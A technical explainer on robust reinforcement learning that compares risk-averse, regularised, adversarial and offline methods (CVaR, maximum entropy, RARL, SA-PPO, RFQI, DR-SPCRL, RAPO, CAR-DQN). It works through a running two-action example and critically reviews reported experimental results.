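If the agent always takes the safe action, every episode in the worst half has a reward of 8, so the score is 8. If it always takes the risky action, the worst 50 of every 100 episodes include 5 with a reward of 0 and 45 with a reward of 9, so the score is 8.1. No mix of the two actions scores higher. The planner that tracks risk levels nevertheless reports 8.5. In its calculation, nature sets the weight on the state with the choice, and the planner then picks the best action for that weight, which is the safe one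 below one half and the risky one above. The score is lowest when the weight is exactly one half, which gives ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5.

No policy can achieve this score, because the agent must choose an action without seeing nature's weights. At a weight of one half, the two actions tie, so the planner may well return the safe action, which is worse.

The error is in the planning method and doesn't undermine the link between CVaR and robustness. Hau and colleagues also showed that the decomposition evaluates any fixed policy correctly and that their result does not affect methods that track the reward accumulated so far. Godbout and Durand found an MDP in which no single policy of this kind is optimal at every starting risk level. They advise designers to train a separate policy for each risk level of interest.

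### Blindness to success

Agents that learn to optimise CVaR by trial and error have a different problem, which is that they can discard most of their data. A typical method runs a batch of episodes and adjusts the policy using only the worst fraction α, so at α = 0.05 it discards 95 of every 100 episodes.

Training on only the worst fifth of episodes may discard the ones that show how to improve. Suppose that 90 of 100 episodes end with a return of 0 and ten earn 8. The worst fifth then consists of twenty episodes with a return of 0, which contain no information about how to earn 8, so learning stalls. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls this "blindness to success".

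One of its experiments offers a short, risky path and a long, safe one. The standard method, GCVaR, learned to avoid the short path. Around the 15th batch, up to half of its episodes took the long path, but it failed to learn from their success. A second version started with little risk aversion and increased it gradually. The optimiser could then use the long-path episodes, but the agent no longer preferred them to the short path. By the time risk aversion was high enough to make the agent avoid the short path, the agent had stopped trying the long one. Only the paper's full method, CeSoR, learned to prefer the long path. It combines the gradual schedule with a sampler that draws dangerous conditions more often, so the same batches include both successes and dangers.

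### Penalties that act like adversaries

Risk-averse objectives reweight outcomes, while regularisers act on the policy or its values. Suppose a designer may have misjudged the average rewards of the actions in one state, and the vector of errors has length at most ρ. If the agent chooses actions with probabilities π, the worst errors cost it

ρ‖π‖, where ‖π‖ = √( Σ π(a)² )

The length ‖π‖ is 1 if the agent always chooses the same action and 1/√n if it chooses evenly among n actions. Planning for the worst rewards is therefore the same as subtracting a penalty for predictable behaviour.

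In the two-action example, the risky action earns 9 on average and the safe action earns 8. The agent always takes the risky action up to ρ = 1. At ρ = 2, its best policy takes the risky action with probability 0.69 and earns at least 7.18 on average, whereas always taking the risky action guarantees only 7 and always taking the safe one only 6. Because this kind of uncertainty treats both rewards as equally doubtful, it makes the agent mix its actions but gives it no particular reason to prefer the safe one.

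Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021), in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, connect such penalties to uncertain transitions as well. If the errors in the transition probabilities have length at most σ, the simplest version of the penalty becomes

‖π‖ × ( ρ + γσ‖V‖ )

where V is the vector of state values. The extended version, *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2023), uses the term "twice regularized" because the penalty depends on both the policy and the values. Like the shortcut of Kumar and colleagues, the simple formula spares the agent a search for the worst model but can make it defend itself against impossible ones.

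### Maximum-entropy learning

The best-known regulariser is entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the agent's choices are. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning maximises the return plus a coefficient times the policy's entropy at each step. Soft actor-critic (SAC) is a popular algorithm of this kind.

For a single step, the best policy chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(average reward / coefficient). At a coefficient of 1, the agent in the two-action example takes the risky action 73% of the time. Its average reward is 8.73 in the nominal environment and 6.54 after the failure chance shifts to 0.4. Compared with always taking the risky action, it loses 0.27 in the nominal environment and gains 0.54 after the shift. Both figures are 27% of those for always taking the safe action, so the break-even chance of the shift is still one in three.

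In *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019), Eysenbach and Levine showed that maximum-entropy learning is equivalent to a game against an adversary that chooses the reward function. The intuition comes from rock-paper-scissors, where an opponent can exploit a player who always plays rock. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, then described which changes the policy withstands. With a finite number of actions and a coefficient of 1, the adversary may replace the reward r with any r̃ that satisfies

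average over episodes of Σ_t log Σ_a exp( r(s_t, a) − r̃(s_t, a) ) ≤ ε

The exponent is the amount by which the adversary lowers the reward of action a. With one state, two actions and ε = 2, the adversary can lower both rewards by 1.31, or lower one by 1.85 and leave the other unchanged. The worst-case return over this set is the entropy-regularised return minus the constant ε, by the same argument as for entropic risk, so the same policy maximises both.

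When ε is 3.05, the set includes the shift that lowers the risky action's average reward from 9 to 6. The mixed policy then guarantees an average of 6.26, compared with 5.95 for always taking the risky action. Always taking the safe action guarantees only 4.95, because the adversary can lower that action's reward instead.

Eysenbach and Levine found that, for a given training reward, raising the entropy coefficient shrinks the set of reward functions covered by this protection. The guaranteed score then includes a larger entropy bonus, so fewer reward functions can meet that score.

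### Protection against changed dynamics

The result for dynamics is weaker. It gives a lower bound on the worst-case return, and the bound applies to a different reward from the one used in training. To protect a positive reward r over T steps, the agent has to train on

(1/T) log r + entropy of the next state

The logarithm makes low rewards matter more. The entropy term favours states where the environment is already unpredictable, which gives an adversary less to exploit. If the noise is the same everywhere, the designer can drop this term. Otherwise, computing it requires a good model of the dynamics.

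The set contains every transition rule p̃ for which

average over episodes of Σ_t log ∬ p(s′ | s_t, a) / p̃(s′ | s_t, a) da ds′ ≤ ε

The ratio is large when an outcome that was common in training becomes rare. A set based on this ratio can therefore include outcomes that never occurred in training, as long as the familiar ones remain likely enough. CVaR and KL sets instead limit how much more common an outcome can become.

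However, it excludes some ordinary faults. In a worked example with Gaussian noise, the adversary can push the next state off course only if it also makes the motion noisier. Eysenbach and Levine calculate that a steady push with no extra noise has an infinite penalty. A worn wheel that makes a robot pull slightly to the left is this kind of fault. Eysenbach and Levine also leave open whether maximum-entropy policies are robust over the more standard KL sets.

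With discrete actions, the budget ε is at least T times the policy's average entropy per step. More random policies therefore have a larger budget for changes in the dynamics, even though a higher entropy coefficient shrinks the set of reward changes they are robust to.

### The 2021 tests

Eysenbach and Levine tested these ideas on simulated robots in *Maximum entropy RL (provably) solves some robust RL problems* (2021). In one task, a robot arm learned to put a peg in a hole. The standard policy always used the same route, while the maximum-entropy policy used many. The researchers then searched for the hole position where each policy performed worst. Both policies always succeeded when the hole moved by no more than 1 cm. When it moved by up to 2 cm, the standard policy almost never succeeded, while the maximum-entropy policy succeeded in 95% of trials. Both failed with larger movements.

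In another task, the robot pushed a puck to a goal, and the researchers placed three blocks across the direct route after training. Over 100 episodes, the standard policy almost always hit the blocks, while the maximum-entropy policy often went around them. In a variant, the researchers knocked the puck aside after 20 steps. Every policy did well without this disturbance, so there was little sign that the entropy term reduced reward, but only the policy with the largest entropy coefficient coped with big displacements.

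Eysenbach also compared maximum-entropy learning with two methods that train against an adversary, using robots whose masses changed after training. With a large entropy coefficient, maximum-entropy learning did at least as well as the adversarial methods over five seeds and 30 episodes per policy. The comparison is not entirely like for like, because the adversarial methods used DDPG, an older base learner. Giving them larger networks, a second value estimate or more exploration mostly did not help, but larger networks made one of them the best method on a hopping robot with a much heavier body. Eysenbach does not claim that maximum-entropy learning outperforms methods designed for robustness.

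In the test of changed rewards on four control tasks, only the maximum-entropy agent kept a high score under the worst reward in the set. This result is less informative than it looks, because that reward is r − log π(a | s), and its average is exactly the entropy-regularised return that the agent had trained to maximise.

A smaller experiment used ten problems, each with five actions and an arbitrary set of five possible reward functions. The researchers searched for a training reward that would make the maximum-entropy policy robust to all five. The policy reached 91% of the best possible worst-case score, compared with 60% for choosing actions at random and 56% for optimising the lowest possible reward of each action.

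All of this protection comes from random behaviour, so a designer who deploys a deterministic version of the trained policy loses the guarantee. Eysenbach and Levine pointed out in 2019 that many papers train a stochastic policy and then evaluate a deterministic version of it.

### Flat optima

A policy network has a large number of adjustable parameters, written θ. A maximum of the return is flat if small changes to θ barely lower the return, and sharp if they lower it a lot. Training for flatness means solving

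max over θ of [ min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of J(θ + δ) ]

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) approximates this by first moving the parameters a distance ρ in the direction that worsens the objective fastest and computing the gradient there. It then returns to the original parameters and updates them with that gradient.

Changing a policy's parameters changes its actions, so a policy at a flat maximum should tolerate small changes to its actions. Different actions lead to different states and rewards, which suggests that the policy may tolerate changes in those too. Lee and Yoon made this connection in 2025. *Flat-RLVR* (Kim, Lee and Yoon, 2026) summarises it by saying that a flatter maximum implies a policy that is more robust to disturbed actions, states and rewards.

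However, J is still the return in the nominal environment. In the two-action example, if θ sets the odds of taking the risky action, J is very flat around a policy that takes it almost every time, because a small change to θ barely changes the policy's behaviour. That policy still averages only about 6 when the failure chance shifts to 0.4. The radius is also hard to interpret, since rescaling the parameters can change the measured flatness without changing any action, although some variants of SAM correct for scale.

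Kim and colleagues applied SAM to language models that learn to reason from automatically checked answers. This training often concentrates a model on a few solution paths. The model becomes more accurate on its first attempt, but given hundreds of attempts, it may solve fewer problems than before training. Their method adds periodic SAM steps to existing algorithms such as GRPO, which scores each answer relative to others for the same question. The table gives the percentage of problems solved in one attempt and in at least one of 256 attempts, averaged over three seeds.

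| Model and task | GRPO, 1 attempt | Flat-GRPO, 1 attempt | GRPO, 256 attempts | Flat-GRPO, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, mathematics | 15.6 | 15.2 | 64.8 | 67.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, mathematics | 6.5 | 6.5 | 48.4 | 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, mathematics | 18.5 | 18.2 | 59.4 | 61.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, programming | 56.7 | 54.5 | 85.6 | 89.6 |

The mathematics gains are small, and their 95% intervals overlap. The programming result is clearer, but it also comes with the largest drop in first-attempt success, 2.2 percentage points. On the mathematics problems, GRPO lost 6.3% that the first model could solve before training and gained 5.4% that it could not. Flat-GRPO lost 2.8% and gained 6.3%. The extra computation was negligible, as each SAM step took 0.43% longer on the 3-billion-parameter model.

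These experiments show that flatness can preserve alternative solutions, which might be useful after a shift. They do not measure stability under a shift, because they vary the number of attempts but keep the problems and the checker the same.

### What each objective covers

In the two-action example, only the risk-averse objectives ever lead the agent to choose the safe action outright, because only they depend on how the risky action's rewards are spread. The other objectives reduce each action's rewards to their average, which is 9 for the risky action and 8 for the safe one.

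| Objective | Shifts it covers | Shifts it leaves open | Choice in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR | Known outcomes become up to 1/α times as likely | Outcomes with no nominal probability, such as a failure of the safe action | Safe when α is below ½ |
| Entropic risk | Any reweighting of known outcomes, with a floor that falls as the KL distance grows | The same as for CVaR | Safe when the coefficient is above about 0.15 |
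| Penalty on policy and values | Reward and transition errors up to a fixed length | Larger errors | A mixture when ρ is above 1 |
| Maximum entropy | Limited cuts in reward, and new dynamics that keep familiar outcomes likely | A steady push without extra noise, or a change that blocks every route the policy uses | Risky 73% of the time at a coefficient of 1 |
| Flat optimum | Disturbances that resemble a small change in the policy's parameters | The intended action having a different result | Risky |

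## How are robust policies trained, and is the training itself stable?

A planner can compute the worst case exactly only if it can go through every state. A walking robot has too many combinations of joint angles and speeds for that, so designers train neural networks by trial and error and approximate the worst case. Most robust methods start from a standard algorithm, called the base learner, and change one part of it.

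PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is a common base algorithm for training robust policies. It repeats three steps. First, it runs the current policy for a batch of episodes. Then it compares the result of each action with the prediction of a critic, a second network that estimates the return from each state. Finally, it makes the actions that did better than predicted more likely, within a limit on how far the policy can change in one update. To train for robustness, a designer can change the simulator that generates the episodes, the observations the policy receives or the target the critic learns to predict.

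### Random simulators and trained opponents

Domain randomisation changes only the simulator. Before each episode, the simulator draws physical parameters ξ, such as masses and friction, from ranges that the designer has chosen. The base learner then solves

max over π of [ average over ξ of J(π, E(ξ)) ]

In the two-action example, suppose the simulator draws the risky action's failure chance uniformly between 0.1 and 0.4. The risky action then averages 7.5, so the agent learns to take the safe one, which always gives 8. If the range is only 0.1 to 0.2, the risky action averages 8.5 and the agent learns to take it instead. The ranges act as an uncertainty set, but the worst draws get no extra weight. EPOpt, a variant, trains only on the worst fraction of episodes, as CVaR does.

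The parameters stay fixed for a whole episode. Kim and Sreenath point out in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) that this is weaker than protection against a rectangular set, where nature can change the dynamics at every step. But keeping them fixed rules out impossible combinations, such as the two opposite winds on the warehouse robot's bridges.

Robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL) replaces the random draws with a second learning agent. This adversary observes the state and pushes the robot, and its reward is the negative of the robot's. The two agents train in turns, each for some updates while the other's policy stays fixed. The largest force the adversary may use serves as the radius. A later version, RAP, trains a population of adversaries, so the robot cannot specialise against one opponent.

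Training against an opponent doesn't always slow learning. In *Benchmarking Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Approaches using safe-control-gym*, Glossop (2022) used several methods to train agents to balance a pole on a cart. RARL and RAP both train against opponents. RARL learned more slowly than PPO, but RAP was among the fastest methods.

### False observations

An adversary can also leave the robot's body alone and falsify its sensor readings. State-adversarial PPO (SA-PPO) defends against this by adding a smoothness penalty to the policy's objective:

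penalty = κ × max over ŝ within ρ of s of KL( π(·|s) ‖ π(·|ŝ) )

Here s is the true state, ŝ a false reading and κ the weight of the penalty. The KL distance measures how much the false reading changes the agent's choice of action. Suppose the warehouse robot drives at full speed until its sensor shows a shelf exactly one metre away, then brakes hard. A sensor error of a few centimetres can switch it from one behaviour to the other, so the penalty is large. A robot that slows down gradually has a small penalty, because small errors don't change its behaviour much. If κ is too large, however, the best policy ignores its observations altogether.

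The penalty treats every change of action as equally bad, whether or not it lowers the return. ATLA (alternating training with learned adversaries) trains an adversary to look for the false readings that lower the return most. While the robot's policy stays fixed, the adversary faces an ordinary MDP in which its action is to choose a false reading and its reward is the negative of the robot's. PPO can therefore train the adversary too, and training alternates between the robot and the adversary, as in RARL. Designers can combine ATLA with SA-PPO's smoothness penalty.

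### Worst-case values from fixed data

Some agents cannot practise at all and have to learn from a fixed record of past transitions. Robust fitted Q-iteration (RFQI) learns from such a record and protects against changed dynamics by altering the critic's target. The ordinary version trains a network Q(s, a) to predict the reward plus γ times the value V(s′) of the recorded next state. RFQI replaces the average of V(s′) with its worst case over a total-variation set of radius ρ:

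max over w of { (1 − ρ)w − E[ max(w − V(s′), 0) ] }

The expectation is over the nominal environment, so the recorded data are enough to estimate it. The formula assumes that nature can always send the agent to a failure state worth 0. In each round, RFQI fits a network that gives the best w for every state and action, then uses the result as the target for Q.

In the two-action example with a radius of 0.1, the best w for the risky action is 10, which gives a value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8. The best w for the safe action is 8, which gives 7.2. Both results match the earlier worst cases for a total-variation set that lets any action fail.

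### Ignorance and change

Agents that learn from fixed data have another problem, and its usual remedy is also called conservatism. An ordinary learner looks for the action with the highest estimated value, even among actions that the data hardly cover. The estimates for those actions can be far too high, and the agent can't check them by trying the actions.

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) adds a penalty to the critic's training loss:

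log Σ_a exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, a_data)

where a_data is the recorded action. Suppose the critic values the risky action at 9, the safe one at 8 and a shortcut that nobody has ever tried at 12. The first term pushes values down in proportion to exp Q, so 94% of the push falls on the shortcut. The second term raises the value of the recorded action. Training continues to lower the shortcut's value until its estimate no longer stands out.

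Pessimistic model-based methods learn several models of the environment from the data and train the agent in them. Where the models' predictions differ, the data are probably sparse. MOPO subtracts a penalty from the reward there, while MOReL ends the episode with a low reward.

These methods protect an agent against its own ignorance of the environment that produced the data. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 trials of the risky action and 5 of the safe one, and the agent subtracts 5/√n from the estimated value of an action tried n times. The adjusted values are 8.84 for the risky action and 5.76 for the safe one, so the agent takes the risky action. This is the wrong choice if the failure chance is about to rise to 0.4. As with the confidence regions used to choose a radius, more data would not reveal the coming change.

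RFQI trains a policy to handle changed dynamics, but it still needs data that cover the states the policy will reach and the actions it will take. Some methods therefore guard against both changed dynamics and gaps in the data, an approach known as "double pessimism".

### How robust training fails

An adversary that is too strong stops the agent from learning. If it can knock over a walking robot no matter what the robot does, every episode ends the same way, and the base learner gets no signal that distinguishes good actions from bad ones. This resembles the "blindness to success" of CVaR training.

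Taking turns can also send the two sides round in circles. Suppose a robot leans to the left by x, an adversary pushes from the left with force y, and the return is xy. Negative numbers mean the right. The solution is for the robot to stand upright and the adversary not to push, so both numbers are 0. Each side improves its own position in turn, with the robot adding y to x and the adversary then subtracting the new x from y. If they start at x = 1 and y = 0, they pass through

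(1, −1), (0, −1), (−1, 0), (−1, 1), (0, 1), (1, 0)

and are back where they started, without ever reaching the solution. Smaller steps only make the loop longer. Kim and Sreenath list such oscillation among the known problems of adversarial training, though they cite earlier work for it and do not measure it themselves.

A large radius can make inaction the best policy. Suppose the warehouse robot can also stay parked for a guaranteed reward of 1. Under RFQI's uncertainty set, the safe action is worth 8 − 8ρ, so a robot that plans for a radius above 0.875 always stays parked.

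In *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, Satheesh, Powell and Aggarwal (2025) trained the Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with PPO against a KL set with a large radius of 1 from the start. In the two-action example, such a set would allow the failure chance to rise from 0.1 to about 0.69. The robot's learning curve was nearly flat. When random actions later replaced 10% of its own, it scored 353, compared with 790 for plain PPO, so training for robustness had made it less robust. The damage depends on the base learner and the task. With SAC on the HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, the same radius lowered the score by less than 3% in the same test.

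### A radius that grows

Satheesh and colleagues propose to start with a small radius and widen it as the agent improves. Their method, DR-SPCRL, uses a formula for the worst case over a KL set of radius ρ:

max over β > 0 of { −(1/β) log E[exp(−βV(s′))] − ρ/β }

The first term is entropic risk with coefficient β, so the learner has to find one number, β, instead of a whole distribution. For the risky action and a radius of 0.311, the best β is about 0.18, and the formula gives 7.74 − 1.74 = 6, which is the action's value when its failure chance is 0.4.

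The formula also shows what a little more robustness would cost. Widening the radius by a small amount lowers the worst-case value by 1/β times that amount. Here 1/β is about 5.6, so raising the radius by 0.01 costs about 0.056. DR-SPCRL trains a network to estimate this cost for each state and action, and after each round it sets

new radius = radius + step × [ 2k(target − radius) − γ/(1 − γ) × average of 1/β ]

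The first term in the brackets pulls the radius towards its target with strength k, and the second holds it back when robustness gives up a lot of reward. The radius stops moving when the two balance, which may happen before it reaches the target. The convergence theorem of Satheesh and colleagues therefore includes an error term that longer training doesn't remove.

The experiments tested the method on four simulated robots, with PPO, SAC and DDPG as base learners. Each run lasted a million steps, and the evaluation covered five seeds per method, with 100 episodes per seed. The tests added noise to observations, replaced some actions with random ones or rescaled the physical parameters. The baselines included the plain base learner, a fixed radius, a radius that grew at a constant rate, a radius drawn at random and two schedules adapted from other curriculum methods. The paper calls the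 random-radius baseline "domain randomization", although that baseline does not vary the physics.

DR-SPCRL was one of the best two methods in 154 of 180 settings. According to the abstract, its return was on average 24.1% higher than with fixed and heuristic schedules. The stronger claim in the results section is that its return was 24.1% higher than the second-best method's. The table shows the returns with PPO when the physical parameters varied by up to 50%, with 95% intervals over the five seeds.

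| Robot | PPO | Fixed radius | DR-SPCRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 386 ± 227 | 478 ± 435 | 935 ± 146 |
| Walker2d | 611 ± 160 | 293 ± 72 | 636 ± 49 |
| Humanoid | 127 ± 9 | 128 ± 11 | 215 ± 113 |
| Hopper | 416 ± 49 | 267 ± 214 | 474 ± 107 |

Only the HalfCheetah gain over PPO is clearly larger than the differences between runs. It is also uncertain why the method works. Satheesh and colleagues describe the nominal dynamics as deterministic, and a KL set around a deterministic transition contains only that transition, so the worst-case guarantee cannot explain the gains. They attribute the higher training returns to a regularising effect that makes the agent explore more widely.

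### An opponent reduced to a few numbers

Kim and Sreenath's robust adversarial policy optimisation (RAPO) deals with the deterministic simulator directly by using an ensemble of simulators that differ in mass, friction and other physical properties. For each state and action the robot encounters, RAPO samples possible next states from this ensemble and applies the same KL formula to their values. A small network predicts β, so the learner does not have to search for it from scratch each time. The critic then learns from the worst-case target, and PPO updates the policy as usual.

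Taking the worst of the sampled next states would be too cautious. It puts all the probability on one of m equally likely samples, which is a KL distance of log m, or 2.3 for ten samples, more than most designers would allow. The prediction of β does not have to be exact, because the formula is almost flat near the best β, so the error in the value grows only with the square of the error in β. In the two-action example, using 0.2 instead of 0.18 changes the worst-case value from 6.00 to 5.97.

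RAPO also changes how often it samples from each simulator. It gives simulator k a weight proportional to

(its original weight) × exp(−b × h_k)

where h_k is the average value of the next states in that simulator. The learner sets b so the weights stay within a chosen KL distance of the original ones. If three equally weighted simulators score 10, 8 and 4 and b is 0.2, their new weights are 17%, 26% and 57%. The hardest simulator gets most of the training, but the others do not disappear.

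This is still a game against an adversary, and it takes more computation per step than PPO. Unlike in RARL, the adversary has no policy of its own to learn. It can only adjust β and the simulator weights within fixed budgets, which limits how far it can overpower the agent.

Kim and Sreenath trained Walker2d, a two-legged robot, with parameters between 0.8 and 1.2 times their nominal values. They then varied its mass, inertia, friction and motor torque one at a time from 0.5 to 1.5 times nominal, with five seeds per setting. RAPO performed close to PPO inside the training range. RAPO's performance declined only modestly outside that range, while PPO's collapsed. Removing either the network that predicts β or the reweighting of simulators made the policy less robust, and removing both caused the steepest drop.

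In a harder task, a quadrotor had to move a load on a flexible cable along a set path. In training, the load weighed up to 0.25 kg and the cable was up to 0.5 m long. The test doubled both limits and the ranges of the random forces. The table gives the average tracking error in centimetres.

| Method | Crashes, changed conditions | Error, changed conditions | Error, training conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
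| RAPO | 0% | 9.4 | 7.6 |
| PPO with domain randomisation | 12% | 14.6 | 7.8 |
| EPOpt | 16% | 13.9 | 9.1 |
| RARL | 25% | 15.2 | 8.4 |
| PPO | 40% | 18.2 | 7.5 |

The errors exclude episodes that ended in a crash, which makes the methods that crashed often look better than they were. The crash rates are also uncertain. Kim and Sreenath say they come from 20 episodes, but 12% and 16% of 20 are not whole numbers. If RAPO did fly 20 episodes without a crash, its true crash rate could be as high as about 14%. That result would distinguish RAPO from PPO, but not from domain randomisation.

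### Do separate runs agree?

A method that produces robust policies on average can still produce a fragile one in a single run. Training stability, the agreement between runs, therefore matters to a designer who can train only once.

Returns varied less across seeds with DR-SPCRL than with plain PPO on two tasks, but more on two others. In the DR-SPCRL table above, the interval over seeds shrank from 59% to 16% of the mean on HalfCheetah and from 26% to 8% on Walker2d. It grew from 12% to 23% on Hopper and from 7% to 53% on Humanoid. Average return on Humanoid rose by 70%, but the wide interval suggests that some of the five runs learned much better policies than others. With so few seeds, the intervals are rough estimates.

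A measure with a similar name concerns something else. Flageat, Lim and Cully (2024), in *Beyond Expected Return*, define "policy reproducibility" as the ability of one finished policy to earn similar returns each time it runs. This is episode stability. They suggest ranking policies by a lower confidence bound:

LCB = average return − α × MAD

MAD is the median absolute deviation, or the median distance of the returns from their median. The user chooses α according to how much they value a steady return.

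Flageat and colleagues ran each trained policy 256 times on two simulated robots with five kinds of noise, using ten seeds per method. They compared SAC and TD3 (a relative of DDPG) with evolution strategies (ES), which change a policy's parameters at random and move towards the changes that raise the return. A variant called R-ES also penalised the standard deviation of the return. On the four-legged Ant with noisy actions, SAC averaged 6,752 with a MAD of 119, while R-ES averaged 4,790 with a MAD of 0.55. R-ES has the higher LCB only if α is above about 17, a strong preference for steadiness. The penalty still worked well compared with plain ES, as R-ES had a lower MAD in all ten combinations of robot and noise and a higher average return in eight of them.

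The MAD has a serious weakness as a measure of risk because it can be unaffected by failures that occur in fewer than half of the episodes. In the two-action example, nine in ten of the risky action's rewards are exactly 10, so the median is 10, the MAD is 0, and the LCB is 9 for any α. With the standard deviation instead, the bound would be 9 − 3α, and the safe action would score higher once α exceeded one third. The MAD would remain 0 even if the chance of failure rose to 0.4. Flageat and colleagues chose the MAD because a few outliers barely affect it, but in a test of robustness those outliers may be the disastrous failures that the test needs to measure.

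### Noisy neighbourhoods

Two policies with the same return can differ in how much damage the next training update would do. In *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) studied the return landscape, which maps a policy's parameters to its return. They found that popular algorithms for controlling simulated robots pass through noisy regions, where a single update can lead to a wide range of returns. They also found simple paths to more stable policies and built a procedure that follows them.

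To measure the noise around a policy, a researcher draws a random batch of data, makes one update, records the new return, then goes back to the original parameters and repeats with another batch. The spread of the recorded returns shows how much the return depends on which batch was drawn. *Moments Matter* (Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer, 2026) compares ways of reducing this spread. One, from Rahn and colleagues, rejects an update if the worst fraction of the returns after it is too low. The paper's own method uses a critic that predicts the whole distribution of returns, and penalises the distribution's kurtosis, a measure of how heavy its tails are. The table gives the standard deviation of the return after one update, averaged over ten seeds.

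| Task | PPO | Rejecting bad updates | Kurtosis penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 106 | 89 | 77 |
| HalfCheetah | 265 | 370 | 413 |
| Hopper | 234 | 207 | 58 |
| Walker2D | 799 | 643 | 196 |

Both methods helped on three tasks and hurt on HalfCheetah, while average returns stayed similar. Jabs and colleagues suggest that the penalty helps when PPO's critic poorly predicts what an update will do. The spread of the critic's predictions correlated with the spread of actual returns at 0.74 on HalfCheetah, but only 0.20 on Walker2D. Four tasks are too few to confirm that explanation.

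This is evidence that accounting for the tails of the return can make training less erratic, but a kurtosis penalty differs from risk aversion. The risky action's rewards have a kurtosis of 8.1 when it fails one time in ten and 1.2 when it fails four times in ten, so the penalty is smaller when the action is more dangerous. Jabs and colleagues also did not test their policies in changed environments.

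Evolution strategies (ES) seem to find policies whose performance is less sensitive to changes in their parameters. They maximise the average return over many randomly altered copies of a policy, which resembles the search for a flat optimum. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) measures how far random changes can move a policy's parameters before half of 64 altered copies fail at the task. In 13 settings with simple control problems and grid worlds, the typical distance was 2.2 to 5.7 times as large for ES as for PPO, depending on the threshold for failure. The comparison covers only policies that could already solve the task, which excludes 27% of PPO's policies from the last five tasks. It also does not show how an ES policy would fare after further training, because training updates move the parameters in directions that depend on the data rather than at random.

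## Must robustness cost reward when nothing changes?

In theory, a robust policy cannot earn a higher expected return in the nominal environment than a policy that truly maximises expected return there. It earns the same return only if it is also optimal in that environment.

When robust planning gives up no reward, it often gains nothing either, because the robust planner may choose the same policy as the reward-maximising one. In the two-action example, this happens if the failure chance cannot rise above 0.15.

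Robustness can be useful without giving up reward when several policies tie for the best nominal return. Suppose the warehouse robot can reach the delivery bay by two equally long aisles, one of which runs along an open ledge. If the wheels never slip in the simulator, both routes earn the same reward, and a reward-maximising robot may learn either. Robust training favours the aisle without the ledge. Policies can also differ in situations that the nominal environment never produces. If nothing ever knocks the robot in training, its nominal return does not depend on how it would react to a knock, so it can learn to recover without giving up reward.

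### When the nominal optimum is already robust

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, prove that an agent can be robust to small errors in its observations without giving up any reward, under one strong assumption. In their setting, an adversary may replace the true state with any reading within a distance ρ of it, while the environment stays the same. They assume that every such reading has the same best action as the true state.

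False readings can only change which actions the agent takes, and no way of choosing actions earns more than the optimal policy does without an attack. Under the assumption, that policy takes the same actions whether or not the adversary interferes, so it still earns this maximum under attack and is optimal in both cases.

Taken literally, the assumption rarely holds in a continuous world. Suppose the robot should keep driving when a shelf is 1.5 metres away and brake when it is 0.5 metres away. A chain of states connects these two situations, with each state within ρ of the next. Under the assumption, neighbours in the chain share a best action, so the best action could never change from driving to braking. The assumption can therefore hold throughout a continuous, connected set of states only if the same action is best in all of them.

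Li and colleagues reply that exceptions are rare. They prove that, if the optimal action values are continuous almost everywhere, every exception lies close to either a state where two actions tie for best or one of a negligible set of discontinuities. They estimate that the volume of exceptions shrinks like ρᵈ, where d is the number of dimensions of the state. That estimate fits isolated ties, but the boundary between states where driving is best and states where braking is best is usually a surface, and the volume within ρ of a surface shrinks only in proportion to ρ.

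A weaker claim holds despite this objection, because choosing the wrong action loses little value near a boundary where two actions tie. If the optimal value of each action changes by at most L per unit of distance, a false reading makes the optimal policy lose at most 2Lρ at each step, and at most 2Lρ/(1 − γ) in total. This bound is small when values change smoothly, but it is useless near a cliff edge, where L is enormous because a few centimetres separate a good outcome from a disaster.

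### Why trained agents still break

Ordinary agents do not resist small observation errors, which is puzzling if the optimal policy already does. Li and colleagues attribute this to how training measures error. A deep Q-network (DQN) learns to predict the value of each action by reducing its average prediction error. That average can be tiny even when the network is badly wrong in a few narrow places.

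Suppose the state is a number between 0 and 1, and the network prefers the wrong action in 50 evenly spaced slivers, each 0.00001 wide. The slivers cover 0.05% of the line, so they hardly affect the nominal return. But an adversary that can shift the observed state by 0.01 can reach a sliver from any state. Li and colleagues prove that such cases exist however small the error is, if it is averaged with any finite power. In the same example, a small *maximum* error confines the vulnerable states to a narrow band around the true boundary between actions.

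Their method, CAR-DQN, approximates the maximum error. For each recorded transition, it searches for the reading within ρ that gives the largest prediction error, and it gives the worst transitions more weight. They tested it on four Atari games, where an attack could change each pixel's brightness by at most 1/255 of the full range. The table compares it with plain DQN and with SA-DQN, which adds a smoothness penalty like that of SA-PPO. Each cell gives the average score without an attack, then the average score under a gradient-based attack.

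| Game | DQN | SA-DQN | CAR-DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 / −21.0 | 21.0 / 21.0 | 21.0 / 21.0 |
| Freeway | 33.9 / 0.0 | 33.6 / 23.4 | 34.0 / 33.7 |
| BankHeist | 1,317 / 22 | 1,249 / 966 | 1,307 / 1,243 |
| RoadRunner | 41,492 / 0 | 33,380 / 20,482 | 49,700 / 43,286 |

In Pong, robust agents lose no reward when there is no attack, because they and standard agents both reach the maximum score of 21. In RoadRunner without an attack, SA-DQN scores 8,112 points lower than a standard agent and CAR-DQN scores 8,208 points higher, although both defend against the same attack. The measured loss of reward can therefore depend more on the training method than on the protection it provides.

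The comparison with DQN favors both robust methods because they started from a standard network that had trained for 6 million steps and then trained for another 4.5 million. But the extra training probably doesn't fully explain CAR-DQN's RoadRunner score. In a separate comparison of error measures, an agent trained on the average error scored 43,795 in RoadRunner without an attack, while a version of CAR-DQN scored 49,500.

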